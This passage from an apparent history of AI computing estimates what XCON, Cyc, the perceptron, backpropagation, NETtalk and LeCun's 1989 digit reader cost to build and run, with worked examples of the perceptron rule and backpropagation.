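2. It compares the 12 modules with the 6 spaces, which takes 72 comparisons, and stores the pairs that belong together. Say there are 5.
3. It combines the 5 pairs with the 2 supplies and stores 10 complete matches.
4. If a third supply arrives, the interpreter combines it with the 5 stored pairs and adds 5 matches. It doesn't look at the modules or the spaces again.
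5. When the program uses up a supply, the interpreter deletes the entries that contain it.

Any other rule that begins with the same two conditions can use the same 5 pairs. The method uses more memory because the interpreter has to keep all the partial matches. It can also become slow if a rule's early conditions match many combinations, so programmers learned to put the most selective conditions first.

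McDermott measured an average of about 150 milliseconds per cycle on a KL-10, which he described as essentially independent of the number of rules and facts. A 1,000-cycle order would therefore take two and a half minutes, the time he reported for late 1979. After allowing for the KL-10's greater speed, this is at least two thousand times as fast as the crude method.

The comparison with the crude method is unfair, though. XCON had about eight rules for each of 84 subtasks, and a simple index by subtask would have let the interpreter skip the rules for every subtask but the current one. That alone would have cut 17 minutes to about eight seconds. On the other hand, XCON's rules had six conditions on average instead of three, and the crude method would have been impractical with six. Either way, a better method solved the problem on the hardware that Digital and Carnegie Mellon already had.

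Speed remained something of a concern at Digital. The average time to configure an order rose to 4 minutes as orders became more complex, and to 5 when XCON began to configure incomplete orders twice. Moving the program from the KL-10 to a VAX tripled the time to 15 minutes. Digital wanted orders configured in less than 2 minutes. Forgy rewrote the interpreter in BLISS, a lower-level language than Lisp, and timing studies suggested that an order would then take about a minute and a half.

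Even the slow version cost little to run. A 1-MIPS VAX priced at $100,000 and run for five years cost about 63 cents per billion instructions, so 15 minutes of its time cost about 57 cents, not counting operators and electricity. At the $50 hourly wage from the earlier invented example, twelve employees cost $1.2 million a year. Digital would have had to process about two million orders a year for the machine time to cost as much.

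### How the rules grew

In 1980 Digital set up a group of twelve to look after XCON: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain and extend the program, and three to fit it into the company's procedures. Creating the program had taken much less work. McDermott wrote the demonstration version in about three person-months and had a usable one in less than a person-year.

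| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration on simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Rules added for special cases |
| June 1980 | 500 | Program rewritten in a newer version of its language |
| December 1980 | 850 | New duties and corrections |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 machines made in the United States, and some others |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

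The demonstration version could configure simple systems, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. It had only a third, because special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task. He got these rules from experts in the usual way for knowledge engineering, and experts explaining one mistake often remembered related cases. They were poor judges of when they had told him everything. They swore they had done so for two subtasks, so he wrote those parts as fixed Lisp routines, which he later had to replace with rules.

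In the autumn of 1979, Digital tested XCON on 50 recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. XCON used about two hours of computing time in total. It made 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human configurers left for the technicians to sort out. Digital's managers expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards.

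XCON's error rate did not fall, although the team had been correcting errors all along. From May to December 1980 the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott found that the causes were spread fairly evenly over five classes, two of which were typing errors in the input and mistaken complaints. The other three, faults in the database, wrong rules and missing rules, would account for about 24% of orders, the same rate as the earlier 12 mistakes in 50. The orders had become more complex, and the program had met only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

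Of the 350 rules added that year, about 100 supplied missing knowledge and the other 250 gave XCON new duties rather than correcting mistakes. One plant, for example, built what it could of an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, and it had complained that XCON made such orders useless by completing them. McDermott's group added some 50 rules so that the program would produce a second layout without the parts that lacked something. Other additions let it arrange cabinets in a real room and follow special instructions for customers who bought many similar machines.

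In 1981 McDermott was pleased with how easily XCON had taken on its new duties. They had required almost no change to the existing rules, which was supposed to be the great advantage of writing knowledge as separate rules. But by 1987, Soloway et al. reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that the system performed satisfactorily but was becoming more and more difficult to change. It had 6,200 rules, and Digital changed half of them every year, or about a dozen every working day.

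Rules that look independent on paper interact when the program runs. Because the interpreter prefers specialised rules, a new rule can stop an older one from applying in situations its author never considered. At 500 rules, a programmer could keep most of these interactions in mind. Rewriting the program helped for a while, and a rewrite in 1980 eliminated a third of the rules. When XCON had grown much larger, Digital developed a new language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it to make it easier to maintain.

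Digital's staff regarded people as the scarce resource. Polit, a member of the company's AI group, judged in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The engineers who took over XCON had no background in AI and needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to do so. They were then too busy to maintain a companion program for sales staff, so Digital had to train others. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

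The company nevertheless thought the program well worth having. A University of Auckland course text reports Digital's claim that XCON saved it around $40 million a year by avoiding mistakes. Digital had an interest in a high figure, because it also sold computers and software for AI. But even a tenth of that saving would have paid for the twelve people of 1980 three times over, though probably not for the larger effort that 6,200 rules required. Feigenbaum (1988), in *The Rise of the Expert Company*, discussed Digital's case under the heading of enlarging customer choice, a benefit that an estimate of savings from avoided mistakes leaves out.

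### Why companies dropped their expert systems

XCON was larger and got more attention than most commercial expert systems. Grandon Gill's *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (*MIS Quarterly*, 1995) surveyed by telephone the first wave of commercial systems, which companies had built in the early and mid-1980s. About a third were still thriving in 1992. Companies had abandoned most of the others, or let them fall into disuse, over the previous five years.

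Gill found that the systems' main problems were managerial. Users had never accepted a system, its developers had left, the handover from development to maintenance had gone badly, or the company had changed its priorities. On the whole, the systems had not failed technically or lost money, and slow or expensive computers were not among the main problems.

The survey covered only systems that somebody had built. A project that needed more computing than a company could afford probably never started, so the cost of computing could have limited the field without appearing among the reasons for abandonment. Even so, most of these systems did a narrow job with a few hundred rules, and by 1992 computers were much faster than they had been in the mid-1980s. If expensive computing had been the problem, owners would have had less and less reason to abandon their systems.

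Later accounts of the industry give computing a larger role, but mostly a commercial one. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, lists insufficient and costly hardware among the ways those firms misread their market. It also lists products that didn't work with customers' existing systems, general tools that customers lacked the skill to use, and a failure to notice the move to personal computers. Cheaper computing badly hurt some of these firms, especially the makers of Lisp machines, by making their specialized equipment unnecessary.

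Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, names several faults in expert systems, including brittleness, lack of common sense, inability to learn, and the expense of building and maintaining them. By brittleness he means that a program gave unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of its knowledge. He adds that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's day, so automating it saves little time. He says companies that sold expert-system tools without any knowledge in them failed because acquiring the knowledge was the main expense, and the tools left that to the customer. Faster computers would not fix any of these faults, except perhaps the inability to learn.

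### Cyc: common sense by hand

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat drew a different conclusion from the brittleness of expert systems. He thought they failed outside their specialties because they lacked general knowledge, and he proposed to write that knowledge down. One of his examples was a skin-disease program that would diagnose measles if someone described a rusty car to it. Medical rule bases leave out the fact that cars don't catch diseases, which a person would already know.

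Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American computer companies had formed in Austin, Texas. He had two further reasons for starting it. Every expert system was written from scratch, and he hoped a shared store of everyday knowledge would make each new one less work to write. He also believed that a program learns best when it already knows a lot. His earlier program Eurisko looked for new concepts and rules of thumb by modifying the ones it had, but it ran out of interesting discoveries. He planned to enter knowledge by hand until about the middle of the 1990s, when he expected Cyc to know enough to read ordinary text and learn most of the rest for itself, with people answering its questions.

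In the mid-1980s Douglas Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about a quarter of a million rules and at least a few hundred person-years of work. That agrees well with XCON's early pace of 750 rules in a little under a person-year, at which 250,000 rules would take some 330 person-years. But XCON's later history suggests how such an estimate can mislead, because half of its rules had to be changed every year. If Cyc's rules had needed changing as often, revision alone would have taken more than 160 people at the same pace. Common sense changes far more slowly than a manufacturer's catalogue, so there was good reason to expect Cyc to avoid this problem. Its difficulty turned out to be that nobody could tell how much common-sense knowledge there was to encode.

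Cyc's staff wrote assertions, which are statements in a formal language based on logic. Examples are that every tree is a plant, or that people are pleased when someone they love achieves something. The staff soon found that no large collection of assertions could be consistent, because a statement may be true in one setting and false in another. For example, Dracula is a vampire in fiction, but vampires do not exist in the real world. The staff therefore divided the knowledge into thousands of contexts, called microtheories, and required consistency only within each one.

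In 1995 Lenat described how this could let a user who asked for a picture of a happy person get one captioned "a man watching his daughter take her first step". A keyword search would have missed the picture because the request and the caption share no important word. To connect them, Cyc needed to know that parents usually love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that such achievements make people happy.

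Lenat moved the project into its own company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. Cycorp built systems for several fields, including one that let medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic query patient records and one that taught mathematics to schoolchildren. It released part of the knowledge base for free as OpenCyc in 2002 and withdrew it in 2017. When Lenat died in 2023, the knowledge base held around 30 million assertions and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build.

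That is more than a hundred times the number of rules originally estimated, though the comparison is rough, since many assertions are simple facts and some came from existing databases. Cyc never reached the stage at which it would learn mainly by reading, and people were still adding knowledge by hand three decades after that stage was due. Critics also complain that outsiders could rarely test the system, and Cycorp took part in few comparisons like DARPA's shared speech tests.

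Cyc's defenders say it should not be judged by its failure to become generally intelligent. Senator considers the systematic formalisation of knowledge an overlooked benefit of the expert-systems boom, and Cyc perhaps the most significant part of it. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could give step-by-step justifications that a person could check, which large language models could not do reliably, and proposed combining the two. This is a reasonable case for Cyc as a component, but a weaker defence of the original plan, in which hand-written common sense was to come first and make learning possible. Programs that learned from text became fluent without Cyc's assertions.

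### What faster machines could have saved

Cyc comes closest to testing whether cheaper computing would have made hand-written knowledge bases succeed. Between 1984 and 2023 the price of a given amount of calculation fell by a factor of a million or more, while Lenat's method stayed much the same. Drawing conclusions by general logic from millions of assertions is very slow, so the staff wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules, each a shortcut for one kind of problem. Faster computers allowed a larger knowledge base and quicker answers, but they didn't reduce the time people spent deciding what to assert.

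Unlimited computing might have spared McDermott about a fifth of the rules he took from the experts for XCON. Of those 480 rules, 96 only determined which subtask to begin and when. With a machine fast enough to search, he might have left those out, stated which arrangements were permissible, and let the program try alternatives until one worked. The other 384 described how real components could fit together, and searching would not have revealed, for example, that a Unibus adaptor needs a particular regulator.

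Learning from examples might have replaced more of the labour, as it had in the soybean experiment. McDermott blamed the tangled state of XCON's rules partly on "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". Michalski's and Quinlan's learning programs existed by then, but they sorted cases into known classes, whereas XCON had to construct a configuration.

The pioneers of expert systems later gave a different reason. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) records a discussion several of them held that year about their work. Reid Smith, who had worked at the oilfield company Schlumberger, recalled that he and his colleagues never had as many labelled examples as modern learning needs, and doubted that others had. Feigenbaum agreed, and contrasted the "gold bar" of a specialist's packaged judgment with the "gold dust" of a hundred thousand labelled pictures. One medical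 system used about 400 rules and 215 cases. The cases were useful because a doctor had explained each diagnosis, and labels alone would not have been enough.

Smith and Feigenbaum were too pessimistic about tasks with short lists of findings, since the Leeds and soybean programs had learned from a few hundred labelled cases. They were thinking mainly of neural networks, which need far more cases. Smith also listed what had changed since: computing power had grown by four orders of magnitude even without special hardware, the internet held thousands of examples of almost everything, and programmers could build on free software.

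Digital's problem would have been awkward for machine learning even with all of these. When the company introduced a new disk drive, no past orders contained it, but the engineers who designed it already knew how it connected. Writing down those connections was quicker than waiting for enough mistakes to learn from. Companies that sell complicated products still use configuration software that relies on constraints written by people, even though computing is now cheap enough for learning.

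No engineer had designed common sense and no specialist could write it all down, but letters, novels and newspapers were full of examples of it. In 1984 very little of that text was machine-readable, and a 1-MIPS computer could not have trained a useful model on it anyway.

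## Neural networks from Perceptrons to backpropagation

Training a network to learn common sense from text was not feasible in 1984, but by the end of that decade far smaller networks were reading handwritten digits. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had built a machine that learned from examples. Few people worked on neural networks between about 1969 and 1986. Training a network is mostly repeated arithmetic, so we can estimate what it would have cost to train the networks of the late 1980s in 1970.

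### The perceptron learning rule

The weights in Rosenblatt's machine, the perceptron, were potentiometers, adjustable resistors like the volume knob on a radio. Motors turned them as the machine learned, according to LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019). Rosenblatt mentioned reading handwriting as a use in interviews as early as 1958. The US Postal Service was one of the first organisations to take an interest, according to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*.

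The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. After each example, the learning rule works as follows:

- If the output is right, change nothing.
- If the output is "no" and should be "yes", add each input to its weight and add 1 to the constant.
- If the output is "yes" and should be "no", subtract each input from its weight and subtract 1 from the constant.

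Suppose the task is to recognise mammals from two inputs, visible hair and giving milk, each 1 or 0. The weights and the constant start at zero.

| Example | Hair | Milk | Total | Output | Correct output | New hair weight, milk weight, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | 1, 0, 1 |
| Lizard | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | 1, 0, 0 |
| Female dolphin | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | 1, 1, 1 |
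| Cow | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bull again | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes | yes | 1, 1, 1 |
| Lizard again | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | 1, 1, 0 |

The last set of weights is right for all four animals, so the rule makes no further changes. Rosenblatt and others proved that the rule always eventually finds weights that are right for every example, if such weights exist.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

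In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied tasks for which no weights give the right output for every input. The best known is "exclusive or", where the output should be "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the constant c. With neither input on, c must be zero or less. With one input on, a + c and b + c must both be above zero, so their sum, a + b + 2c, must be too. With both on, a + b + c must be zero or less, and since c is also zero or less, so is a + b + 2c. It can't be both, so no weights work and the learning rule never stops changing them.

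Most of *Perceptrons* concerns a larger kind of perceptron, in which a first layer of fixed detectors examines a picture and a single trainable unit weighs their outputs. Minsky and Papert used the word "order" for the largest number of points that any one detector examines. One theorem is about parity, whether a picture has an odd number of black points. Parity doesn't depend on which points are black, so one can average the weights over every rearrangement of the points and still get the right answers. The weighted total then depends only on the number of black points, and for a perceptron of order k it is a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. Because the right answer changes each time another point turns black, the total for a picture of 100 points must cross zero 100 times, but a polynomial of degree k can cross zero at most k times. So some detector has to examine all 100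 points.

Another theorem shows that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is all in one piece if its detectors each see only a small neighbourhood, a type the book calls diameter-limited. Suppose a figure has three long parallel bars, one above another, and at each end a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. The figure is in one piece only when one link goes up and the other goes down, since otherwise the top or bottom bar is loose. The perceptron should output "one piece" only when its weighted total is above zero. Starting with both links up, moving either link down alone must therefore raise the total above zero. Because no detector can see both ends at once, moving both links adds the two increases together. The total is then above zero again, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "one piece".

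These proofs hold however fast the computer is. *Chapter 9* of a set of Polish university course notes on neural networks points out that they don't cover networks whose first layer can also learn. Two extra units are enough to compute "exclusive or". One comes on when at least one input is on, the other when both are, and the output unit comes on when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no general way to learn the weights for such networks from examples. Minsky and Papert judged the extension to more layers to be "sterile", but they described this as an intuition and called for research to confirm or reject it.

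### Whether the book ended the research

The course notes call the confusion between single-layer perceptrons and neural networks in general "the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI". *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, an Indiana University course page, gives the other half of the usual account, that Minsky and Papert pointed out that computers lacked the power for large networks. Kube-Dojo's *Chapter 17* calls the usual story, in which the proof appears and funding vanishes, "too sharp".

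Olazaran, who follows the main groups separately, also doubts it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to train multilayer networks and had turned in the 1960s to adaptive filters, single-layer devices that clean up signals. The group at SRI had moved on to a robot that planned its actions with symbolic methods. Rosenblatt went on with perceptrons until he died in 1971. All three had lacked a method for training multilayer networks, a problem Olazaran calls a "reverse salient", a historian's term for the lagging part that holds up the rest of a technology. In his view, symbolic AI was by then becoming an established field with its own funding and authority, and this led people to read the book as proof that neural networks were finished.

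Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* puts more weight on the technical failure. Liu argues that connectionism died in the 1960s because nobody could make it work at a larger scale and came back in the 1980s because backpropagation removed that obstacle.

The dates support Olazaran and Liu over the usual story that *Perceptrons* ended neural network research, since two of the three groups had left the field before the book came out. But Minsky and Papert had been presenting their arguments for several years by then, so the dates don't entirely rule out their influence. The book itself probably did more to deter students and funders than to change the minds of researchers who already knew the problem. Either way, research stopped for lack of a method for training multilayer networks, which backpropagation later provided.

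### Backpropagation step by step

The perceptron rule can adjust a unit only if the unit's correct output is known. In a network of several layers, the examples give correct outputs only for the last layer, not for the hidden units before it. Backpropagation calculates how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly. This requires that a small change in a weight cause a small change in the output, so researchers replaced the yes-or-no threshold with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When the curve's value is y, its slope is y × (1 - y).

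An example network has one input, two hidden units, A and B, and one output unit. The input is 1 and the correct output is 1. The weights from the input to A and B are both 0, and the weights from A and B to the output are 2 and -1.

1. Run the network forward. A and B each receive a total of 0, which the curve turns into 0.5. The output unit receives 2 × 0.5 - 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which the curve turns into 0.62.
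2. Calculate the error signal at the output. The output is 0.38 too low, and the slope there is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.235. Multiplying them gives 0.089.
3. Pass the signal back. For each hidden unit, multiply 0.089 by the weight that joins the unit to the output and by the unit's own slope, 0.25. The result is 0.044 for A and -0.022 for B, which means that A's value should rise and B's should fall.
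4. Change every weight by the signal at its far end multiplied by the value that passed along it. The weights to the output become 2.044 and -0.956, and the weights to A and B become 0.044 and -0.022.

When run again, the network gives 0.64 instead of 0.62. If the network has more layers, step 3 is repeated for each one. Practical programs also scale the changes by a learning rate and average them over several examples.

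Without backpropagation, one could still train a network by changing one weight slightly, rerunning the network to see whether the error fell, and repeating this for every weight. A network of 18,629 weights would then need 18,629 forward runs for each example, while backpropagation needs about as much arithmetic as three forward runs. Anyone training a network of that size without backpropagation would therefore have needed about 6,000 times as much computing power.

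### From 1970 to 1986

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, set out the core calculation of backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis. He was studying how the rounding errors made at each step of a long computation affect its result, and he showed that working backward from the result gives the effect of every step in a single pass. He didn't apply this to neural networks. In 1974 Paul Werbos used a similar backward calculation in a Harvard thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences. Most short histories start with Werbos, including the one in *Lecture 18* of a Stanford AI course (Finn and Anari, 2020). Werbos later recalled proposing a joint paper on multilayer networks to Minsky in the early 1970s and being turned down. Yann LeCun, then a student in Paris, published his own version of the method in 1985.

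The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Nature*, reached far more people, partly because it showed what hidden units could learn. One of its networks learned 100 facts about an English and an Italian family, such as who was whose aunt. One hidden unit came to distinguish the English people from the Italians, although the network's inputs did not label anyone's nationality. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) already listed uses of backpropagation in speech recognition, data compression, backgammon and inferring an object's shape from its shading. By 1988 DARPA had commissioned a national study of the field.

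Slow machines do not explain the sixteen-year delay. The family network had a little under 600 weights and went through its 100 facts some 1,500 times, which comes to 86 million uses of a weight. A 1-MIPS computer can do that in little more than an hour, even at the slow rate that Sejnowski and Rosenberg measured. A PDP-10 could have done it in 1970, and the typical researcher's machine of 1986 was hardly faster, so something other than speed must have changed. Fewer people shared each machine by 1986, which made experiments easier, but an experiment this small was never hard to arrange.

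Slow hardware may have delayed backpropagation indirectly. LeCun writes that the available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced research on neural networks. Early networks used units that were either on or off, so their outputs could be combined with weights without multiplication. The smooth units that backpropagation needs require a multiplication for almost every connection, which was slow on the machines of the 1950s. Researchers used to on-off units had no slopes to work with, so they had little reason to look for a method based on slopes. This explanation is plausible for Rosenblatt's generation. By 1970, though, the PDP-10 could multiply fractions in hardware, and Linnainmaa's method was in a library. The people who wanted to train networks had not met the people who knew how to calculate slopes, and after *Perceptrons* few researchers were looking for a way to train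 them.

### The arithmetic of training

The computing needed to train a network is roughly

connections × examples × passes × operations per connection

where a pass is one trip through all the examples. The last factor is easy to underestimate. In principle each connection needs about three operations per example, but in practice the program must also fetch the numbers from memory, keep count of where it is and put the results back. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that a network of 10,000 weights learned from about two letters a second on a VAX-11/780, the usual yardstick for 1 MIPS. That comes to 20,000 connections a second, or 50 instructions for each. At this rate the small network described at the beginning, with its 10,000 weights, 10,000 examples and 100 passes, would have taken nearly six days to train instead of eight hours.

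Sejnowski and Rosenberg's network, NETtalk, learned to pronounce English. It took seven letters at a time and output the sound of the middle one. Each position had 29 input units, one for each letter or punctuation mark, and only one was on at a time. The 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units describing features of the sound, such as whether the lips close. In one run, NETtalk trained on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech and got 95% of the sounds right after 50 passes. If the words average five characters, counting spaces, each pass has about 5,100 examples.

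The second network read digits from handwritten zip codes. LeCun, Boser and colleagues described it in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). They trained it at Bell Laboratories on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 points supplied by the US Postal Service. The network had only 9,760 weights, but it used most of them many times over. Its first layer applied 12 small detectors, each with 25 weights, at successive positions across the image, rather than connecting every point to every unit. One digit therefore took about 64,000 multiplications in the forward run. The 23 training passes took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation rated at about 10 MIPS.

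| | NETtalk | Digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| Connections used per example | 18,629 | about 64,000 |
| Examples | about 5,100 letters | 7,291 digits |
| Passes | 50 | 23 |
| Total uses of a connection | 4.8 billion | 10.7 billion |
| Time at 1 MIPS, at 50 instructions per use | 2.8 days | 6.2 days |
| Time at 1 MIPS, converted from the published run | "a few days" | 30 days |
| Cost of the machine time in 1970 | $750 to $1,500 | $1,700 to $16,000 |

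The cost row is Moravec's price for a PDP-10 in the 1970s, $500,000 to $1 million, spread over five years of continuous use, or about $270 to $550 a day. Staff and electricity would add to this, and a commercial computing bureau would have charged several times more.

The two estimates of time agree for NETtalk but differ by a factor of five for the digit reader. The workstation was slower at multiplying fractions than its MIPS rating suggests, and the digit reader's training method needed extra arithmetic to estimate how sharply the error curved in each direction. LeCun's group also used a general-purpose simulator, which probably added some overhead. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of BBN's contract for speech recognition in the 1970s.

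In 1970, a PDP-10 user with a tenth of the machine would still have waited four weeks for one NETtalk run, and a project needs many runs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg tried networks with no hidden units and with up to 120, windows of three to eleven letters, and one or two hidden layers. They said they kept to small networks because of limited computing resources, and the longest window did better than the standard one. Thirty runs at 1970 prices would have cost $20,000 to $45,000, enough to need a funder who believed in the idea.

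A better program could have greatly reduced that sum. Only 7 of NETtalk's 203 inputs were on at any moment, and a connection from an input that is off adds nothing to the total. Skipping those connections would have left about 2,600 of the 18,629, or a seventh of the work.

In a discussion of the essay, Liu goes further, claiming that networks of about 20,000 weights were affordable even in the 1960s. The arithmetic above supports this for NETtalk. Liu's own example is TD-Gammon, a network of the early 1990s that learned backgammon by playing against itself and needed about 20 trillion operations. Liu prices computing in 1970 at a dollar for a million operations a second, but by Moravec's figures the price was at least half a million times higher. A PDP-10 would have needed about 230 days for TD-Gammon even at one instruction per operation, and several years at the rate measured for NETtalk.

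Liu also suggests a special machine that stores the weights in magnetic cores, the small rings that served as computer memory, and updates all of them at once. With 10,000 weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, the machine would perform 100 million operations a second and finish in about two days. A computer engineer in the same discussion objects to the expense. An ordinary computer reuses one small arithmetic circuit, but a network uses every weight for every output, so a machine that does this in parallel needs a great many circuits. SRI did build a learning machine with a grid of magnetic cores in 1962, so the proposal isn't absurd, but its price is unknown.

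### What the networks could do

NETtalk was a research model, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not claim that it matched commercial products. On 1,000 common words, a network with no hidden units, in effect a row of perceptrons, got at most 82% of the sounds right, while one with 120 hidden units got 98%. The difference is a fair measure of what backpropagation added and Rosenblatt's generation lacked. After learning only those 1,000 words, the larger network got 77% of the sounds right on a dictionary of 20,012 words, and five passes through the dictionary raised this to 90%. At that rate, a six-sound word comes out entirely right only about half the time.

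DECtalk, a commercial product of the time, used a table of irregular words and hand-written rules for the rest. NETtalk would have had an advantage where memory was scarce, because its weights needed only about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took up nearly 2 million. Its main expense was preparing the training examples. According to a 1993 interview, as summarised by Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, preparing the training set took three months and training took a few days. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, three months of work would have cost about $25,000. A few days on a VAX cost less than $300.

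The digit reader was closer to a product. It got 5% of the test digits wrong when it had to classify every one. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), reports that a network of this kind had a 1% error rate when it could reject the roughly 9% of digits it classified with the least confidence and leave them to people. If rejections fall at random, about 62% of five-digit codes would contain no rejected digits.

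LeCun's group still designed part of the network by hand. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, describes the group's previous system, which combined classical image processing with a neural network whose first layer had hand-chosen weights. LeCun's group let the new network learn these weights too, but chose the layout of the connections themselves. They designed it so that the network would detect a stroke in the same way wherever it appeared, and said they aimed to leave as few weights as possible for training to determine. Joining all 256 points to all 768 units of the first layer would have created about 197,000 weights, far too many for 7,291 examples. The restricted layout therefore reduced the number of examples needed as well as the amount of computing. It descended from Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980, so researchers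 in 1970 could not have drawn on it.

### Rerunning the digit reader in 2022

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit reader. Training took about 90 seconds on a fanless laptop, some 3,000 times faster than the original run. The original images seem to have been lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, to the same size. He then asked how much the methods of 2022 and, separately, more examples would have improved the network.

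| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original, as published in 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 82 |
| With a newer measure of error and a newer way of adjusting weights | 72 |
| Also with copies of the images shifted by up to one point | 43 |
| Also with dropout and a different function in the units | 32 |
| Reconstruction with 50,000 examples and no newer methods | 54 |
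| Newer methods and 50,000 examples | 24 |

Dropout switches off a random quarter of the units in one layer at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The newer methods alone removed about 60% of the mistakes, while training on seven times as many examples, without those methods, removed about a third. None of the newer methods needed a faster machine, though they needed more passes through the training data. Karpathy estimated that they would have lengthened the 1989 training from three days to almost twelve, which Bell Laboratories could have managed.

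The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the newer methods. Karpathy chose them with thirty years of hindsight and checked the number of test errors as he worked, which tends to favour methods that happen to suit those digits. He made no similar effort to get the best results from the larger set.

More data would also have needed more computing. Karpathy made 100 passes through the 50,000 examples, or 5 million presentations instead of 168,000. That would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation, and between six months and two and a half years on a PDP-10 of 1970. The shifted copies gave the same sort of benefit without anybody having to label new examples, but they required more passes, so they replaced clerks' time with machine time.

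### Hinton's list against the arithmetic

The rerun tests some of Hinton's four complaints (too little data, slow computers, bad starting weights and the wrong function inside the units) on a real network. Changing the function alone made no substantial difference to the digit reader, and its starting weights worked well enough. The function and the starting weights matter in much deeper networks. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so each layer can shrink the error signal to a quarter or less on its way back, unless the weights are large. About a sixteenth of the signal remains after two layers, and learning still works, but after ten layers only about a millionth remains and the early layers hardly learn at all. The function that later replaced the sigmoid has a slope of exactly 1 wherever a unit is on, and careful starting weights also keep the signal from fading.

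Researchers could easily have tried either correction in 1986, but the problem appears only in deep networks, and they had little reason to train those while examples were few and machines were slow. Karpathy notes that many of the inventions since 1989 become relevant only in much larger models. So from 1986 on, the shortage of ideas partly resulted from the shortage of computing. Before 1986, the missing idea was backpropagation itself, which would have been useful in networks of any size.

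Hinton's estimate that computers were millions of times too slow fits the case of AlexNet well. This network from his laboratory, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, used about 0.7 billion connections for each photograph and made some 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs in training. At 50 instructions for each use of a connection, a 1-MIPS machine would have taken about 120,000 years. Finishing in a week would have required a machine six million times faster. At 1970 prices the run would have cost $12 billion to $24 billion, and the higher figure is close to the cost of the Apollo programme. Researchers also could not have obtained that many labelled photographs at the time.

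The networks of the period fall into groups by price. The small demonstrations of 1986 would have cost tens of dollars to run in 1970. NETtalk and the digit reader would have cost from under $1,000 to $16,000, which any laboratory that owned a PDP-10 could have afforded. TD-Gammon, or a digit reader with 50,000 examples, would have occupied a large machine for much of its working life. Recognising objects in photographs would have cost more than any government would have considered paying.

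A network that was affordable to train could still be too expensive to use. Reading a digit takes about a third as much computation as training on it, or roughly one second at 1 MIPS, so a five-digit zip code takes a little over five seconds. A PDP-10 running day and night could have read about 16,000 envelopes a day. This would have cost 1.7 to 3.4 cents per envelope when a letter stamp cost 6 cents, and the Postal Service would have done better to pay clerks. On a 1990 personal computer, which provided the same speed for $1,000, the cost per envelope was a few thousandths of a cent.

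In 1970, such networks would have been most useful for research. For a few thousand dollars, they could have shown that hidden units can learn features nobody had programmed, which Minsky and Papert had doubted. For diagnosis from a short list of findings, counting methods and decision trees were cheaper and easier to understand.

Researchers lost interest in neural networks even as computing prices fell. In an interview summarised in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun calls the years after the first successes a "black period" in which people mocked neural networks, and he stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002. Computers kept getting faster throughout that time, but so did the rival statistical methods that ran on them, which often did as well on collections of a few thousand examples. Meanwhile, banks used a descendant of the digit reader to read several million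 cheques a day, according to *Gradient-based learning applied to document recognition*.

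## Lisp machines, the Fifth Generation project and the Connection Machine

Symbolic AI had specialized computers, whereas LeCun's group trained its digit reader on a general-purpose Sun workstation. In the 1980s several companies sold Lisp machines, designed to run Lisp, the language of most American AI research. Japan's Fifth Generation project built parallel computers for programs written as logical rules. The Connection Machine, originally designed for reasoning over large stores of facts, had tens of thousands of tiny processors. If suitable hardware decides which method wins, these machines should have given symbolic AI a lasting advantage.

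### Why Lisp ran badly on ordinary computers

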